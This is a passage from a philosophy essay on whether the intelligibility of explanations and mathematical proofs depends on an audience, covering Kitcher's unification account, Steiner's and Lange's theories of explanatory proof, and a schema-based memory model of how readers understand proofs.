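Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert dealt with the problem in 1994 by counting what goes into a derivation as well as what comes out. Schurz (2014) explains in *Unification and Explanation* that, on their account, adding a hypothesis to our basic assumptions reduces unification, adding an observation leaves it unchanged, and deriving an observation increases it. For the stones and the ice, we add one law and derive twelve observations. If we derive each fact from itself, the list of basic facts gets no shorter, so unification doesn't increase. "Whatever God wants happens,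 and God wants P, therefore P" does even worse, since every fact we derive requires a new speculation about God's wishes. Gijsbers accepts that this solves the problem of spurious unification.

Schurz and Lambert treat understanding as relative to the belief system of an audience, which may be a person or a community. On their account, an argument gives understanding if adding it makes that system more unified. The system includes the arguments the audience has mastered as well as the statements it accepts.

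The arguments matter because they affect what needs explaining. In Schurz's example, your colleague Peter flies past your third-floor window. If someone tells you he was flying past the fifth floor a second ago, you could have predicted what you saw, but you are as puzzled as before. It is more satisfying to hear that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet. Gijsbers objected that if we can easily imagine why the fire brigade might be there, we can easily imagine why Peter might fall, so the fall needed explaining no more than the test did. Schurz replied that before you heard the answer, you may not have had the argument that leads from the test to the fall.

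This is a reader model, because it describes what the audience believes and which arguments it knows. It contains no theory of how people think, so it fits the no-psychology claim in the narrower sense. But the costs might depend on psychology, because they are supposed to reflect the "cognitive complexity" of each statement. Schurz and Lambert treat general and theoretical statements as more complex than particular observations, and leave the exact values open. Setting them would require deciding whether complexity means length in some formal language or difficulty for people.

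### Causes and effects

Hempel's model could not distinguish the derivation of a flagpole's shadow from the derivation of its height, and Kitcher faces the same problem. He answers that the explanatory store already contains a pattern that derives a thing's size from its origin and later history. That pattern works for towers, mountains and embryos. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows works only for things that cast shadows, so adding it would give us an extra pattern and no new conclusions.

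Barnes (1992) argued in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that no such answer can work, because unifying power by its nature cannot account for the direction of explanation. Gijsbers develops a similar idea. We could replace Kitcher's pattern with one that runs backwards, and derive a thing's earlier size from its present size and the changes in between. Because the known fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, the backward pattern would yield as many conclusions as the forward one if we had all the relevant facts. A mountain's present height would then explain its original height just as well as its original height explains its present height.

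Kitcher cannot reply that the forward pattern is the one that follows the causes, because he thinks our ideas about causes come from earlier generations' attempts to unify their beliefs. He therefore needs unification to settle the direction first. Schurz and Lambert avoid the problem by adding a theory of causality to the belief system and giving a bonus to arguments that run from causes to effects.

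If Barnes and Gijsbers are right, the direction of explanation has to come from something other than unification. It might come from causal relationships in the world, as some ontic accounts hold. Those relationships would not depend on an audience either, so the objection weakens unification more than it weakens the claim that understanding can be measured without reference to an audience.

### What the measure takes from its users

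Suppose that Kitcher could solve both of these problems. His measure would still take three things from the people who use it.

1. The beliefs in K. Kitcher says that he is describing the explanations that would be acceptable to people with those beliefs. Gijsbers points out that a community might know the length of a flagpole's shadow but have no record of how the pole came to be there. For that community, the shadow pattern yields a conclusion that no other pattern does, so it has a claim to a place in the store. For a community with the builder's records, it has none.
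2. The language that decides which arguments are alike. Kitcher allows only predicates that are projectable, which means that finding them in some cases gives us reason to expect them in others. "Salt" is projectable, but "either hexed by a magician or made of sodium chloride" is not. The community's own language sets this standard. A community that saw falling and sliding as quite different kinds of motion might find the single pattern for stones and ice as artificial as the magician's predicate, and would then count two patterns where we count one.
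3. The weights. Suppose K also contains the fact that one of the stones is red, and a pattern that derives the colour of a stone from its minerals. If we add this pattern, we have thirteen conclusions from two patterns instead of twelve from one. Kitcher's rule doesn't rank these stores, because neither is at least as good as the other in every respect. But the redness of the stone has an explanation only in the larger store.

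Kitcher was aware of all three. On the weights, he hoped that whenever two sets of patterns have different advantages, there is another set that combines them. He called this principle (O), for optimism, and admitted that he didn't know whether it was true. He also thought his incomplete rules were good enough for the cases philosophers argue about, such as the flagpole and the magician's salt.

Kitcher argued that a community may not adopt whatever beliefs or language would make its theories look more unified. It also has to answer the existing arguments against the change, as Darwin did when he replied to objections about gaps in the fossil record and the apparent stability of species. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift would have unified a good deal of geology, but in the 1920s and 1930s geologists thought they had a compelling argument that continents cannot move, and Wegener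 could not rebut it. Kitcher's condition may make a community's verdict reasonable even when, as in this case, it is wrong, but the verdict still depends on what the community believes.

Kitcher's most ambitious reply is that he had so far defined only acceptable explanations. He proposed that a correct explanation is one that belongs to the explanatory store in the limit, as science develops indefinitely under rational principles, including the search for unification. He defined truth and genuine projectability by the same limit. This was also his answer to David Lewis, who had asked what happens if the world isn't unified. Kitcher held that no causal order exists independently of our search for order, though the search might end with many basic patterns or with few.

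The limit removes the beliefs of any actual community from the definition, but the definition may still depend on people. Kitcher describes a process that begins with the unconnected beliefs of our remote ancestors and depends at every stage on judgements about which things are alike. He gives no argument that another species, starting from other judgements, would end up with the same store. Even if it did, the ideal store might be of little use for defining intelligibility, because it could consist of derivations that no present reader can follow.

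Roland doubts that the principles would pick out a single store even for us. He takes any set of patterns, rewrites every premise in the form "God willed that ..." and adds the premise "whatever God wills obtains". The rewritten set has the same number of patterns, yields the same conclusions and is just as stringent. It might even count as more unified, since all its patterns now have something in common. We can't reject it on the ground that God is idle in these arguments, because Kitcher identifies the idle parts of a theory by looking at which parts its explanatory patterns use, and the rewritten patterns all use God. God would count as idle only if we had already chosen the original patterns.

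Kitcher has a simpler defence. His official definition requires the premises of an explanation to come from K, so a community that has no beliefs about God's will can reject the rewritten patterns at once. He treats this requirement as an idealisation, however, because scientists sometimes accept new premises on the ground that they would explain a lot. Where he keeps the requirement, the choice between the two sets depends on the community's beliefs. Schurz and Lambert's measure would also favour the original patterns, since it counts every claim about what God willed against the rewritten ones.

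### Three proofs of one theorem

Mathematics should suit Kitcher's account well, because mathematicians explain things without appealing to causes. His example is equations in one unknown. By the end of the eighteenth century mathematicians could solve all equations up to the fourth degree, with a different trick for each kind. Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought that the tricks didn't show why these equations could be solved. Évariste Galois later gave a single criterion that covers all of them, which Kitcher regards as an explanation because it replaces several patterns with one.

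Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu (2008) tested Kitcher's theory in *Beyond Unification*, using Gregory Brumfiel's textbook on real algebraic geometry. The book is about real closed fields, which are number systems in which the same elementary statements are true as in the real numbers. An elementary statement mentions only numbers in the system, their sums and products, and which of them is larger.

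Hafner and Mancosu compared three ways of proving the same theorem about these systems. The first is Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given elementary statement is true of them. The second is to prove the theorem for the real numbers, using any tools, and then transfer it to the other systems, which is legitimate because they all satisfy the same elementary statements. The third, Brumfiel's own, is a direct proof that works in the same way for every such system.

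Brumfiel prefers the direct proofs because he thinks a transferred proof establishes the theorem for every system but explains it only for the real numbers. The mechanical procedure is a single pattern that yields every true elementary statement about these systems, while the direct proofs need many. So Kitcher's measure, which counts patterns, favours a kind of proof that Brumfiel ranks below his own.

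This is one textbook and one mathematician's judgement, and Kitcher could reply that Brumfiel is mistaken about what explains what. But Kitcher used mathematicians' judgements, such as Lagrange's, as evidence for his theory, so he can't easily dismiss them when they go against it. I suspect the mismatch arises because Kitcher's measure ignores what a derivation is like to read. The mechanical procedure may need an enormous number of steps, few of which need correspond to any idea a geometer would recognise. Kitcher's measure still counts it as one pattern, however long its proofs are.

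### The person who grasps the explanation

The philosopher Sorin Bangu has asked whether an objective measure of understanding can leave out the person who grasps the explanation. Friedman inferred directly that a theory makes the world more comprehensible if it leaves us with fewer independent facts. That inference is plausible for people, perhaps partly because one pattern is easier to remember than twelve, but it requires someone to comprehend the world.

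Kitcher's own remarks about students suggest the same thing. He notes that many students know the equations of a theory but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter, and concludes that knowing a theory requires internalising its argument patterns. This brings him close to de Regt, for whom understanding requires skill. But a store's unifying power depends only on which patterns it contains and what they yield, so it would be the same if nobody had internalised any of them. A student might recite the pattern for slopes and drops without realising that she should use 90 degrees for a falling stone. She would then have the best explanatory store in the table but still not understand why the stone took as long as it did to land.

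## Is the power to explain a property of the proof itself?

On Kitcher's account, we can tell whether a proof explains its theorem only by comparing it with the other arguments that a community accepts. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, objects that we can often tell from the details of the proof alone. If he is right, the power to explain might be a property of the proof, like its length, which would make it a promising basis for a definition of intelligibility that doesn't depend on the audience.

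The distinction between proofs that explain and proofs that don't is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained in the *Port-Royal Logic* that a proof by contradiction convinces us that something is so without showing us why. An explanatory proof, in the modern sense, shows both that its theorem holds and why.

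### Two proofs about a sum

The standard example is the theorem that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100, the sum is 5,050.

One can prove by induction that the first n positive whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. The formula holds for n = 1, because 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. If it holds for some number k, the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. Adding the next number, k + 1, gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k, so the formula also holds for k + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, for 3 and for every later number.

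One can also write the sum down twice, the second time in reverse:

```
S = 1 +    2    + ... + (n − 1) + n
S = n + (n − 1) + ... +    2    + 1
```

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. Therefore 2S = n(n + 1), so S = n(n + 1)/2.

Wilhelm notes in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations* that people generally think the reversed-sum proof explains the theorem better than the induction proof. It shows where each part of the formula comes from: n + 1 is the total of a column, n is the number of columns, and we divide by two because we wrote the sum twice. The columns all have the same total because, at each step to the right, the upper number rises by one and the lower number falls by one. A reader of the induction proof has to start with the formula, and at the end she knows it is correct but may have no idea why anyone would have thought of it.

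However, the philosopher James Robert Brown, whom Wilhelm quotes, thinks that induction probably explains this theorem better than a picture does. Wilhelm mentions that induction might be preferable because it relies on each number having a successor, which may be the property that explains most facts about whole numbers.

### What the disagreement could be about

Brown and the majority might disagree about a property of the proofs, or they might only be reporting what each proof does for them. Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *Mathematical Explanation*, separate these possibilities by applying the distinction between ontic and epistemic accounts to proofs. A proof has explanatory value on an ontic account if and only if the proof itself explains the theorem, and on an epistemic account if and only if an argument that includes it gives a particular agent understanding of the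 theorem.

By their test, an account is epistemic if it allows "this proof explains this theorem" to be true relative to one person and false relative to another. On an ontic account, the 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis might already explain why it is true, whereas on an epistemic account they explain nothing until somebody understands them.

Understanding here means being able to do certain things, such as answer challenges to a proof or identify its key features, so Trout's doubts about the feeling of understanding don't apply. An agent can be a person, a community or a sophisticated automated theorem prover.

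Whoever wants an ontic account has to say which feature makes a proof explanatory. The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed one in 1978.

### Steiner's characterising property

A characterising property picks out an object uniquely within a family of related objects. On Steiner's account, a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characterising property of something the theorem mentions. Replacing that property with the corresponding property of another member of the family, while keeping the idea of the proof, must also give a related theorem.

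The proof by prime factorisation that the square root of 2 is irrational shows how this works. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Squaring a number doubles how often each prime appears in it, so if p and q are positive whole numbers, 2 appears an even number of times in p² and in q². It therefore appears an odd number of times in 2q². So p² and 2q² are always different, and no fraction p/q is the square root of 2.

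The proof depends on the prime factorisation of 2, which distinguishes 2 from every other whole number. If we replace 2 with 3, the same argument shows that √3 is irrational. If we replace it with 4, the argument breaks down, because 2 now appears an even number of times on both sides, and √4 is a whole number. We can see that the argument works exactly when some prime appears an odd number of times in the number under the root sign. The reversed-sum proof also seems to pass. If we use the odd numbers 1 + 3 + ... + (2n − 1) instead, each column adds up to 2n, and the sum is n².

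The philosophers Michael Resnik and David Kushner raised the intermediate value theorem as an objection. The theorem says that a continuous function on an interval of the real numbers that starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere in between. Lange reports that they thought the theorem's standard proof is explanatory if any proof is. But the proof fails if we replace the interval with anything else. On the rational numbers, for example, x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but never zero, because √2 is irrational. The proof also fails on two separate intervals, where a continuous function can be −1 on one and 1 on the other.

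Lange's own counterexample uses an isosceles trapezoid, which has two parallel sides and two slanted sides of equal length. Points M and N lie on the left slanted side, with M above N, and points K and L lie on the right slanted side at the same heights as M and N. The theorem is that the diagonals ML and KN are equally long. If we fold the figure down the middle, M lands on K and L lands on N, so one diagonal lands on the other. This explanation is very satisfying, but it doesn't work for a lopsided trapezoid, which has no line to fold along.

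Steiner might answer that the collapse is informative because it shows that the theorem depends on the symmetry. I think this answer has some merit, but it would mean giving up the requirement that the varied proof lead to a new theorem.

Lange also argues that Steiner's account counts some proofs as explanatory when they aren't. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. A good explanation is that at least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. We can also prove this by induction, by checking 1 × 2 × 3 and then showing that moving from one product to the next always adds a multiple of 6. Steiner thought that induction proofs usually can't be varied in the way his account requires, but this one is easy to vary to show that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24. Lange still thinks that it doesn't explain the result, because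 it treats the first case separately.

Even without these objections, Steiner would have to say who chooses the family. He admitted that the notion is relative, since an object can belong to several families and have several characterisations. The number 2, for example, can be characterised by its factorisation or as the successor of 1. Delarivière and colleagues think that Steiner nevertheless meant to count every proof that fits his criteria as explanatory. If so, he could avoid referring to a reader by requiring only that some suitable family exists. But he would still need to say when two proofs share an idea, and it is hard to see how he could do that without asking what mathematicians find similar.

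### Lange's calculator numbers

Lange begins from what people notice about a theorem. His best-known example uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator, which has 7 8 9 in the top row, 4 5 6 in the middle and 1 2 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37.

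We could prove this by doing sixteen divisions. But the theorem would then seem to be a coincidence. Alternatively, we can notice that the three digits always go up or down by equal steps, so they are a, a + d and a + 2d for some a and d. The number is then

100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a,

which equals 111,111a + 12,210d, or 1,221 × (91a + 10d). Since 1,221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is divisible by 37, and the reason is the same in each case.

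According to Lange, this theorem strikes us for its unity, meaning that one property holds of all sixteen numbers. The second proof explains the theorem because it derives that unity from something else the numbers have in common. In general, he thinks a proof explains a theorem when some feature of the result is salient and the proof exploits a feature of the same kind in the set-up. The salient feature can also be a symmetry, as in the trapezoid, or simplicity.

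He takes another example from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A generator picks a number p uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Somebody makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2,001, as it is for every other number of heads from 0 to 2,000.

One can prove this with a long integral in which nearly everything cancels at the end, but Zeitz says that this proof sheds "no real light" on the answer. He prefers to imagine that the same generator also decides each toss, by picking a new number and calling the toss heads if that number is below p. That gives 2,001 numbers, including p. Because they all come from the same generator, p is equally likely to come anywhere when we rank them by size. Its place in the ranking determines how many heads there are, so every number of heads is equally likely.

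Lange thinks that if the chance of 1,000 heads had been some complicated expression, there would have been nothing to explain beyond proving it. Few people would ask why the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4. Some striking facts have no explanation. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, which repeats the block 1828, and mathematicians regard this as an amusing coincidence.

### Who decides what is salient?

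On Lange's account, a feature is salient because somebody notices it, and what a person notices can depend on what they have just read. One can prove the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n by pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. If n is odd, the middle number has no partner, so that case needs a separate calculation, which also gives n(n + 1)/2. Before reading this proof, hardly anyone would wonder why the formula is the same for odd and even n. Afterwards the agreement looks like a coincidence, and the reversed-sum proof explains it because the numbers balance around their midpoint in both cases.

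Lange accepts that beings from another planet, if they found different features salient, should regard different proofs as explanatory. He adds that if they never cared about symmetry, unity or simplicity, we could hardly say that they were doing mathematics. That may be so, but it only restricts who counts as a mathematician, and so how different the readers can be. Whether a proof is explanatory still depends on its readers.

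On Lange's account, a proof can explain in one context and fail to explain in another, so the account isn't purely ontic by the test that Delarivière and colleagues give. Lange does insist that explanation isn't merely subjective. He thinks that once we know which feature is salient, it is no longer up to us whether a proof exploits a similar feature.

Resnik and Kushner go further and doubt that any proof explains except in relation to what someone wants to know. On their view, as Lange describes it, calling a proof explanatory for an audience means only that it is the kind of proof the audience wants. Lange replies that someone may want to see all sixteen divisions for the calculator numbers, but will be more puzzled once she gets them. This example shows that getting the proof one wanted isn't enough for an explanation. It doesn't show that there could be an explanation if nobody had found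 anything puzzling, and Lange seems to agree with Resnik and Kushner that there couldn't be.

D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, question the salience condition. Gauss found eight proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a surprising relationship between pairs of prime numbers, because he wanted to understand it better. He couldn't have named a particular feature that a good explanation had to match. In other cases the explanation comes before the question. Euclid knew that if a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Nobody thought this needed explaining until algebraists found number systems in which some numbers that can't be broken into smaller factors lack the property. So a reader's puzzlement may be much vaguer than Lange requires, or come later.

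### Explaining without a proof

The discussion so far has assumed that proofs are what explain theorems. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, calls this assumption "proof chauvinism" and gives examples of theorems that explain other facts on their own. Eli Maor, for instance, states without proof that a whole number is the sum of two squares if and only if every prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 appears an even number of times in its factorisation. He then says that this explains why 12, whose factorisation contains the prime 3 once, is not the sum of two squares.

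Galois's work on equations, which Kitcher counted as a case of unification, is another example. D'Alessandro points out that when mathematicians say what explains why some equations are solvable, they name Galois's theorems or his theory as a whole, not his proofs, which were obscure and full of gaps.

Lange agrees that a theorem can explain its instances, but only if it has a proof that handles all of them in the same way. D'Alessandro uses conjectures to argue against this. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Its known proofs depend on enormous computer calculations. In 2016 the graph theorist Paul Seymour suggested that the "real" reason might be Hadwiger's conjecture, a more general claim about networks that nobody had then proved. According to D'Alessandro, mathematicians would think that the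 conjecture explained the four-colour theorem even if its proof turned out to be just as messy. That is a guess about what they would say, and Lange could reply that they are quietly hoping for a uniform proof.

If D'Alessandro is right, the power to explain is often a property of a theorem. This fits an ontic account, because the theorem's relation to other facts need not depend on who knows about it. It also means that a proof nobody can read might still give mathematicians a useful explanation of something else, as long as they can understand the theorem it proves.

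### Better and worse explanations

Wilhelm thinks philosophers should ask when one proof is at least as explanatory as another before they ask which proofs explain. He compares proofs of the same theorem from the same premises and proposes that the more explanatory proof strikes a better balance between simplicity and structural depth. Simplicity depends on how many lines a fully formal version of the proof has, how long those lines are, and how many non-logical symbols they contain. Depth is how much the facts in the proof illuminate the structures it is about.

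The second proof about calculator numbers does better on both counts. It is shorter than sixteen divisions, and the fact that the digits go up by equal steps reveals more than the fact that 123321 is divisible by 37. Direct proofs also do better than proofs by contradiction on this account. When Wilhelm writes out the proof about √2 both ways, the direct version takes seven steps and the version by contradiction takes eight.

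Wilhelm presents this as an objective relation between proofs, one that holds whatever anyone thinks of them. Simplicity is easier to defend as objective than depth, because a computer could count the lines and symbols. But he has to assume that our sense of which informal proofs are simple matches the count. His example is a five-line formal proof that every statement implies itself. It is short, but I doubt that many people who work through it feel they now see why a statement implies itself. He doesn't analyse depth and explains it only through examples, so readers have to judge for themselves which facts are deep.

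Wilhelm does bring in people when he asks whether a proof explains a theorem at all, rather than whether it explains it better than another proof. A proof explains if its degree of explanatoriness is above a threshold, which depends on the context, including people's background knowledge and cognitive capacities. To find the threshold, one would have to ask people which proofs they count as explanations. He also says that an explanatory proof provides only a basis for understanding, because a reader still has to be comfortable with the notation and know enough mathematics. So even if his ranking is objective, the top-ranked proof could still be unintelligible to most of its readers.

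### One proof and two readers

Delarivière and colleagues defend an epistemic account on which whether a proof explains a theorem depends on the reader in at least two ways. First, it depends on what she knows and can do. Someone who has never learned that prime factorisation is unique can follow the arithmetic in the proof about √2, but she has no reason to believe that p² and 2q² must be different. The proof will explain the theorem to her only once she learns that factorisation is unique.

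A reader's interests matter too. In the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass gave a formula for a continuous curve that has no tangent anywhere. In 1904, Helge von Koch accepted the example but complained that the formula hides the curve's geometrical nature, so one doesn't see why it has no tangent. He built his own example geometrically, which led to the snowflake curve. Von Koch evidently knew enough to follow Weierstrass, but he wanted a different kind of understanding. Weierstrass distrusted geometrical pictures and would not have wanted the kind von Koch sought.

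The account can redescribe Steiner's explanations. Delarivière and colleagues take their example from Erik Weber and Liza Verhoeven, who offered it as a case that fits Steiner's theory. The law of cosines says that in any triangle a² + b² − 2ab cos C = c², where C is the angle between sides a and b. If C is 90 degrees, its cosine is zero, and we get Pythagoras' theorem. If C is larger, we get c² > a² + b². For Steiner, the right angle is the characterising property, and the proof explains the theorem because we can vary that angle.

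Delarivière and colleagues say that the proof is only part of the explanation. The rest is an argument that picks out the right angle and shows how the theorem changes for other triangles. If the explanation works for someone, she becomes able to say what the right angle contributes and to give a similar argument for an obtuse triangle. A reader who knows no trigonometry gains neither ability. A reader who wants to know about the faces of a tetrahedron, the three-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, may need another proof, because she has a different family in mind.

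The same goes for the proof that √2 is irrational. If it has explained the theorem to a student, she should be able to show that √12 is irrational without starting again, because the prime 3 appears only once in the factorization of 12. This changes Steiner's test from whether a proof can be varied to whether a particular reader can vary it.

The contextual account also helps with a disagreement over which proof of the Pythagorean theorem explains it better. Wilhelm mentions the proof from the law of cosines as a poor explanation compared with Euclid's proof. On the contextual account, Euclid's proof might be better for someone who wants to see how the squares on the sides fit together, and the proof from the law of cosines for someone who wants to know what is special about right angles.

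The account's weakness is that it rules out rather little. Delarivière and colleagues say that context also determines which kind of understanding is valuable, and they accept several theories of explanation side by side until there is a reason to drop one. They deny that this makes every choice acceptable. Once we decide which abilities count, we can check whether a reader has them. The account doesn't tell us which abilities to choose, but it doesn't require a theory of how readers acquire them either. It could therefore fit the no-psychology claim that we must describe an audience but don't need to know how its members think.

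D'Alessandro and Lehet combine understanding with objectivity in another way. They hold that something explains if it meets an explanatory objective, such as finding what a result depends on or making it vivid. We can choose our objectives, but whether a given proof meets them is a matter of fact. They answer the worry that people differ too much for a general theory by saying that most of us are built on "the same cognitive template". This is a claim about human psychology, close to Friedman's hope that what is comprehensible might be constant across a large class of people. Some objectives, such as unifying several subjects, may be the same for any mind, but whether a proof is vivid depends on who is reading it.

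### Where the reader comes in

The ontic accounts do best at judging which of two proofs explains better. If we grant Wilhelm an objective notion of depth, he can rank proofs without a reader and needs one only to set the threshold above which a proof counts as explaining. Steiner's account needs a reader earlier if somebody has to choose the family of related objects or judge that two proofs share an idea. He can avoid the choice of family by letting any suitable family count, but he has given no rule for recognising the same idea in a different proof.

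Lange first needs a reader to make some feature of the theorem salient. After that, he thinks, the proof either exploits a similar feature or it doesn't. For Resnik and Kushner, whether a proof explains depends entirely on the reader's question. D'Alessandro and Lehet need someone to have an objective, and for objectives such as vividness they also need a reader to decide whether the proof has met it. For Delarivière and colleagues, a proof explains only once someone has gained an ability from it.

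## Do explanatory features matter only because of how human memory works?

Delarivière and colleagues hold that a proof explains only once someone has gained something from it. If they are right, we may not need a separate theory of what explanations are. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld drew this conclusion in 2014 for explanations of every kind. Friedman wanted a theory of explanation to account for understanding, whereas Wilkenfeld defines explanations as whatever produces understanding in the right circumstances and in the right way.

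On his definition, a speaker explains something to an audience if and only if she produces a representation, such as a proof or a diagram, that improves the audience's understanding when they take it in properly, and she intends to explain or to cause understanding. The word "properly" excludes cases such as a magic spell that puts the understanding straight into people's heads. A speaker can be her own audience, as when a student explains a text to herself while reading it.

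An explanation, as distinct from an act of explaining, is any content that someone could use in such an act. An attempt to explain may fail because the content is too taxing for its audience, but the same content might succeed with another. Wilkenfeld admits that this definition is permissive. Seventeen million lines of code proving the Riemann hypothesis might count as an explanation if some possible audience could take them in. So the definition refers to an audience without specifying which one, and judging whether the code is intelligible to mathematicians would still require a description of mathematicians.

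Some evidence suggests that ordinary usage fits the definition. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, report experiments suggesting that people are more likely to call a speech act an explanation when it causes understanding in the hearer. Hempel could accept this evidence about how people use the word and still insist that a stricter notion is better for science.

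### A simple model of the reader

In 2021, the mathematics education researchers Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos applied Wilkenfeld's definition to proofs, partly to account for how people recognise an explanatory proof. Resnik and Kushner report that the logician Solomon Feferman gave Steiner a proof that seemed explanatory and challenged him to find its characterising property. Steiner found one, but Feferman had evidently judged the proof explanatory without seeing any such property. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that readers instead notice how much their own understanding has improved, though they can misjudge this.

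To say which proofs will improve understanding, they use a deliberately simple model of the mind, limited to what nearly all researchers in the field would accept. It has three kinds of memory:

- Sensory memory holds impressions of what a person sees and hears for a short time, long enough for her to attend to some of them.
- Working memory is the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about at the moment. It takes only a few items, and loses them within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them.
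- Long-term memory has no practical limit on its size. It holds schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge that a person can treat as a single item.

Schemas let people get round the limits of working memory. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos give the example of the telephone number 01123581321, which is hard to remember while looking for a phone. Its digits are the start of the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Someone who already knows the sequence and notices this has one thing to remember instead of eleven. Chess grandmasters likewise recognise many positions at a glance because they have learned schemas for them.

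The model also has separate channels for words and images, each with its own limit, so a person can take in more if some of the material is verbal and some is visual.

In this model, a reader understands a proof by attending to the right parts of it, bringing relevant schemas from long-term memory into working memory, combining them with the new information, and storing the result as a better schema. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos measure the improvement against Kelp's ideal of complete and well-connected knowledge. A good proof should therefore direct the reader's attention well, connect with what she already knows and avoid overloading her working memory.

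### Why each feature would help

In the proof that √2 is irrational, Steiner's characterising property is the prime factorisation of 2, a number the theorem mentions. People retrieve stored information more easily when something in front of them refers to it. A reader who has a schema for prime factorisation will therefore tend to recall it when the proof mentions the property, and she can see where the new fact belongs. A reader who has never learned about factorisation has no schema to recall, even though the property is still in the proof. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos treat this as a correction to Steiner.

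Lange's salient features work in a similar way. The theorem about calculator numbers makes a reader notice that sixteen numbers share a property. The better proof depends on another property they share, the equal steps between their digits. Because the reader is already looking for what the numbers share, she is more likely to notice the equal steps and to recall what she knows about evenly spaced numbers.

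A shared argument pattern helps a student combine schemas. She may have one schema for falling stones and another for ice sliding down a slope. When she learns a single pattern of Kitcher's kind that covers both, she brings the two schemas into working memory, merges them and stores the result. Her knowledge is then better connected, and she can recall one schema where she used to need two.

The model also suggests that people often find proofs with pictures explanatory because pictures and text use different channels. It predicts that a picture without words would explain less well than the same picture with text. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found in an earlier study that mathematicians and students were more persuaded by a visual argument when a description accompanied it, but persuasion may not be the same as explanation.

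They conclude that characterising properties, salience and unification tend to accompany explanatoriness but do not define it. These features make a proof more likely to produce understanding, but a proof could explain its theorem without any of them, and even one with all three could fail to explain anything to a reader who lacks the right schemas.

### What the model says about particular proofs

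The digit 7 appears 50,000 times in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. One can prove this by counting the sevens up to 100, then up to 1,000, and so on. One can also include 0 and write every number with five digits, so that 306 becomes 00306. The list then contains every combination of five digits exactly once, which makes 500,000 digits in all. By symmetry, the ten digits appear equally often, so each appears 50,000 times.

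Lange thinks only the second proof explains the result. According to Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, the first proof uses only schemas that most readers have already mastered, so it adds little. The second shows readers that they can treat numbers as strings of symbols, which connects their schema for numbers with methods for counting combinations.

The model also predicts that proofs by contradiction will often explain poorly. One proof that there are infinitely many primes supposes that there is a largest prime and derives a contradiction. Readers have no well-organised schema for a largest prime and no reason to store one. This prediction can be tested, because the proof has a direct version. If you multiply any finite list of primes together and add 1, every prime factor of the result is missing from the list. If Inglis and Mejía-Ramos are right, readers should find the direct version more explanatory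 even though the central idea is the same.

D'Alessandro and Lehet, who also define explanation by understanding, think that good schemas are the wrong thing to look for. A reader of the proof about calculator numbers understands why they are all divisible by 37 but knows almost nothing else about them, so her schema is poor. Graph theorists have rich schemas about maps and colourings. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken drew on that knowledge in their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, yet mathematicians still say they don't see why the theorem is true. D'Alessandro and Lehet compare the schema theory to the claim that owning a car is the same as being rich, since the two tend to occur together but a person can have either without the other.

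They also object that if a proof must improve the reader's schemas to be explanatory, it stops explaining the theorem to her once she has mastered the proof. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos reply that an expert who calls an elementary proof explanatory is imagining what it would do for a beginner. That may be what a teacher means, but the reply is less convincing when a mathematician says that a proof she knows well still shows her why the theorem holds.

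These are good objections to identifying understanding with schemas, but they weaken the derivation less. Even if understanding means answering a specific question, as it seems to with the calculator numbers, a reader still has to attend to the answer and hold its parts in mind.

### Which steps depend on being human?

The derivation begins with facts about people, but most of its steps rely on weaker assumptions. A retrieval cue would help any learner that has more knowledge than it can search at once. Salience would help any reader that has to choose what to attend to. Merging two schemas would help any learner that thinks in a small workspace and can learn to treat many items as one. A machine that meets these conditions should benefit for the same reasons.

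A reader with little memory benefits from a shared pattern only if it can learn to group things. A pocket calculator has very little memory but cannot do this, so a shared pattern does not help it. Separate channels for words and images are much more specific to creatures like us. A reader that received everything as a single stream of symbols might gain nothing from having half of a proof in pictures.

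Learners with the same kind of memory could also have different schemas, and different features might then be salient to them, as with Lange's beings from another planet. So the derivation gives some reason to expect that limited learners will all prefer proofs that fit their schemas, but no reason to expect them to prefer the same proofs.

This supports Friedman's view more than the no-audience claim. The description "any learner with a small workspace and a large store of schemas" covers far more than humans, but it is still a model of the reader. Because it includes how the reader remembers and attends, it is also a thin theory of psychology, even in the narrow sense.

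### What an ontic theorist can accept

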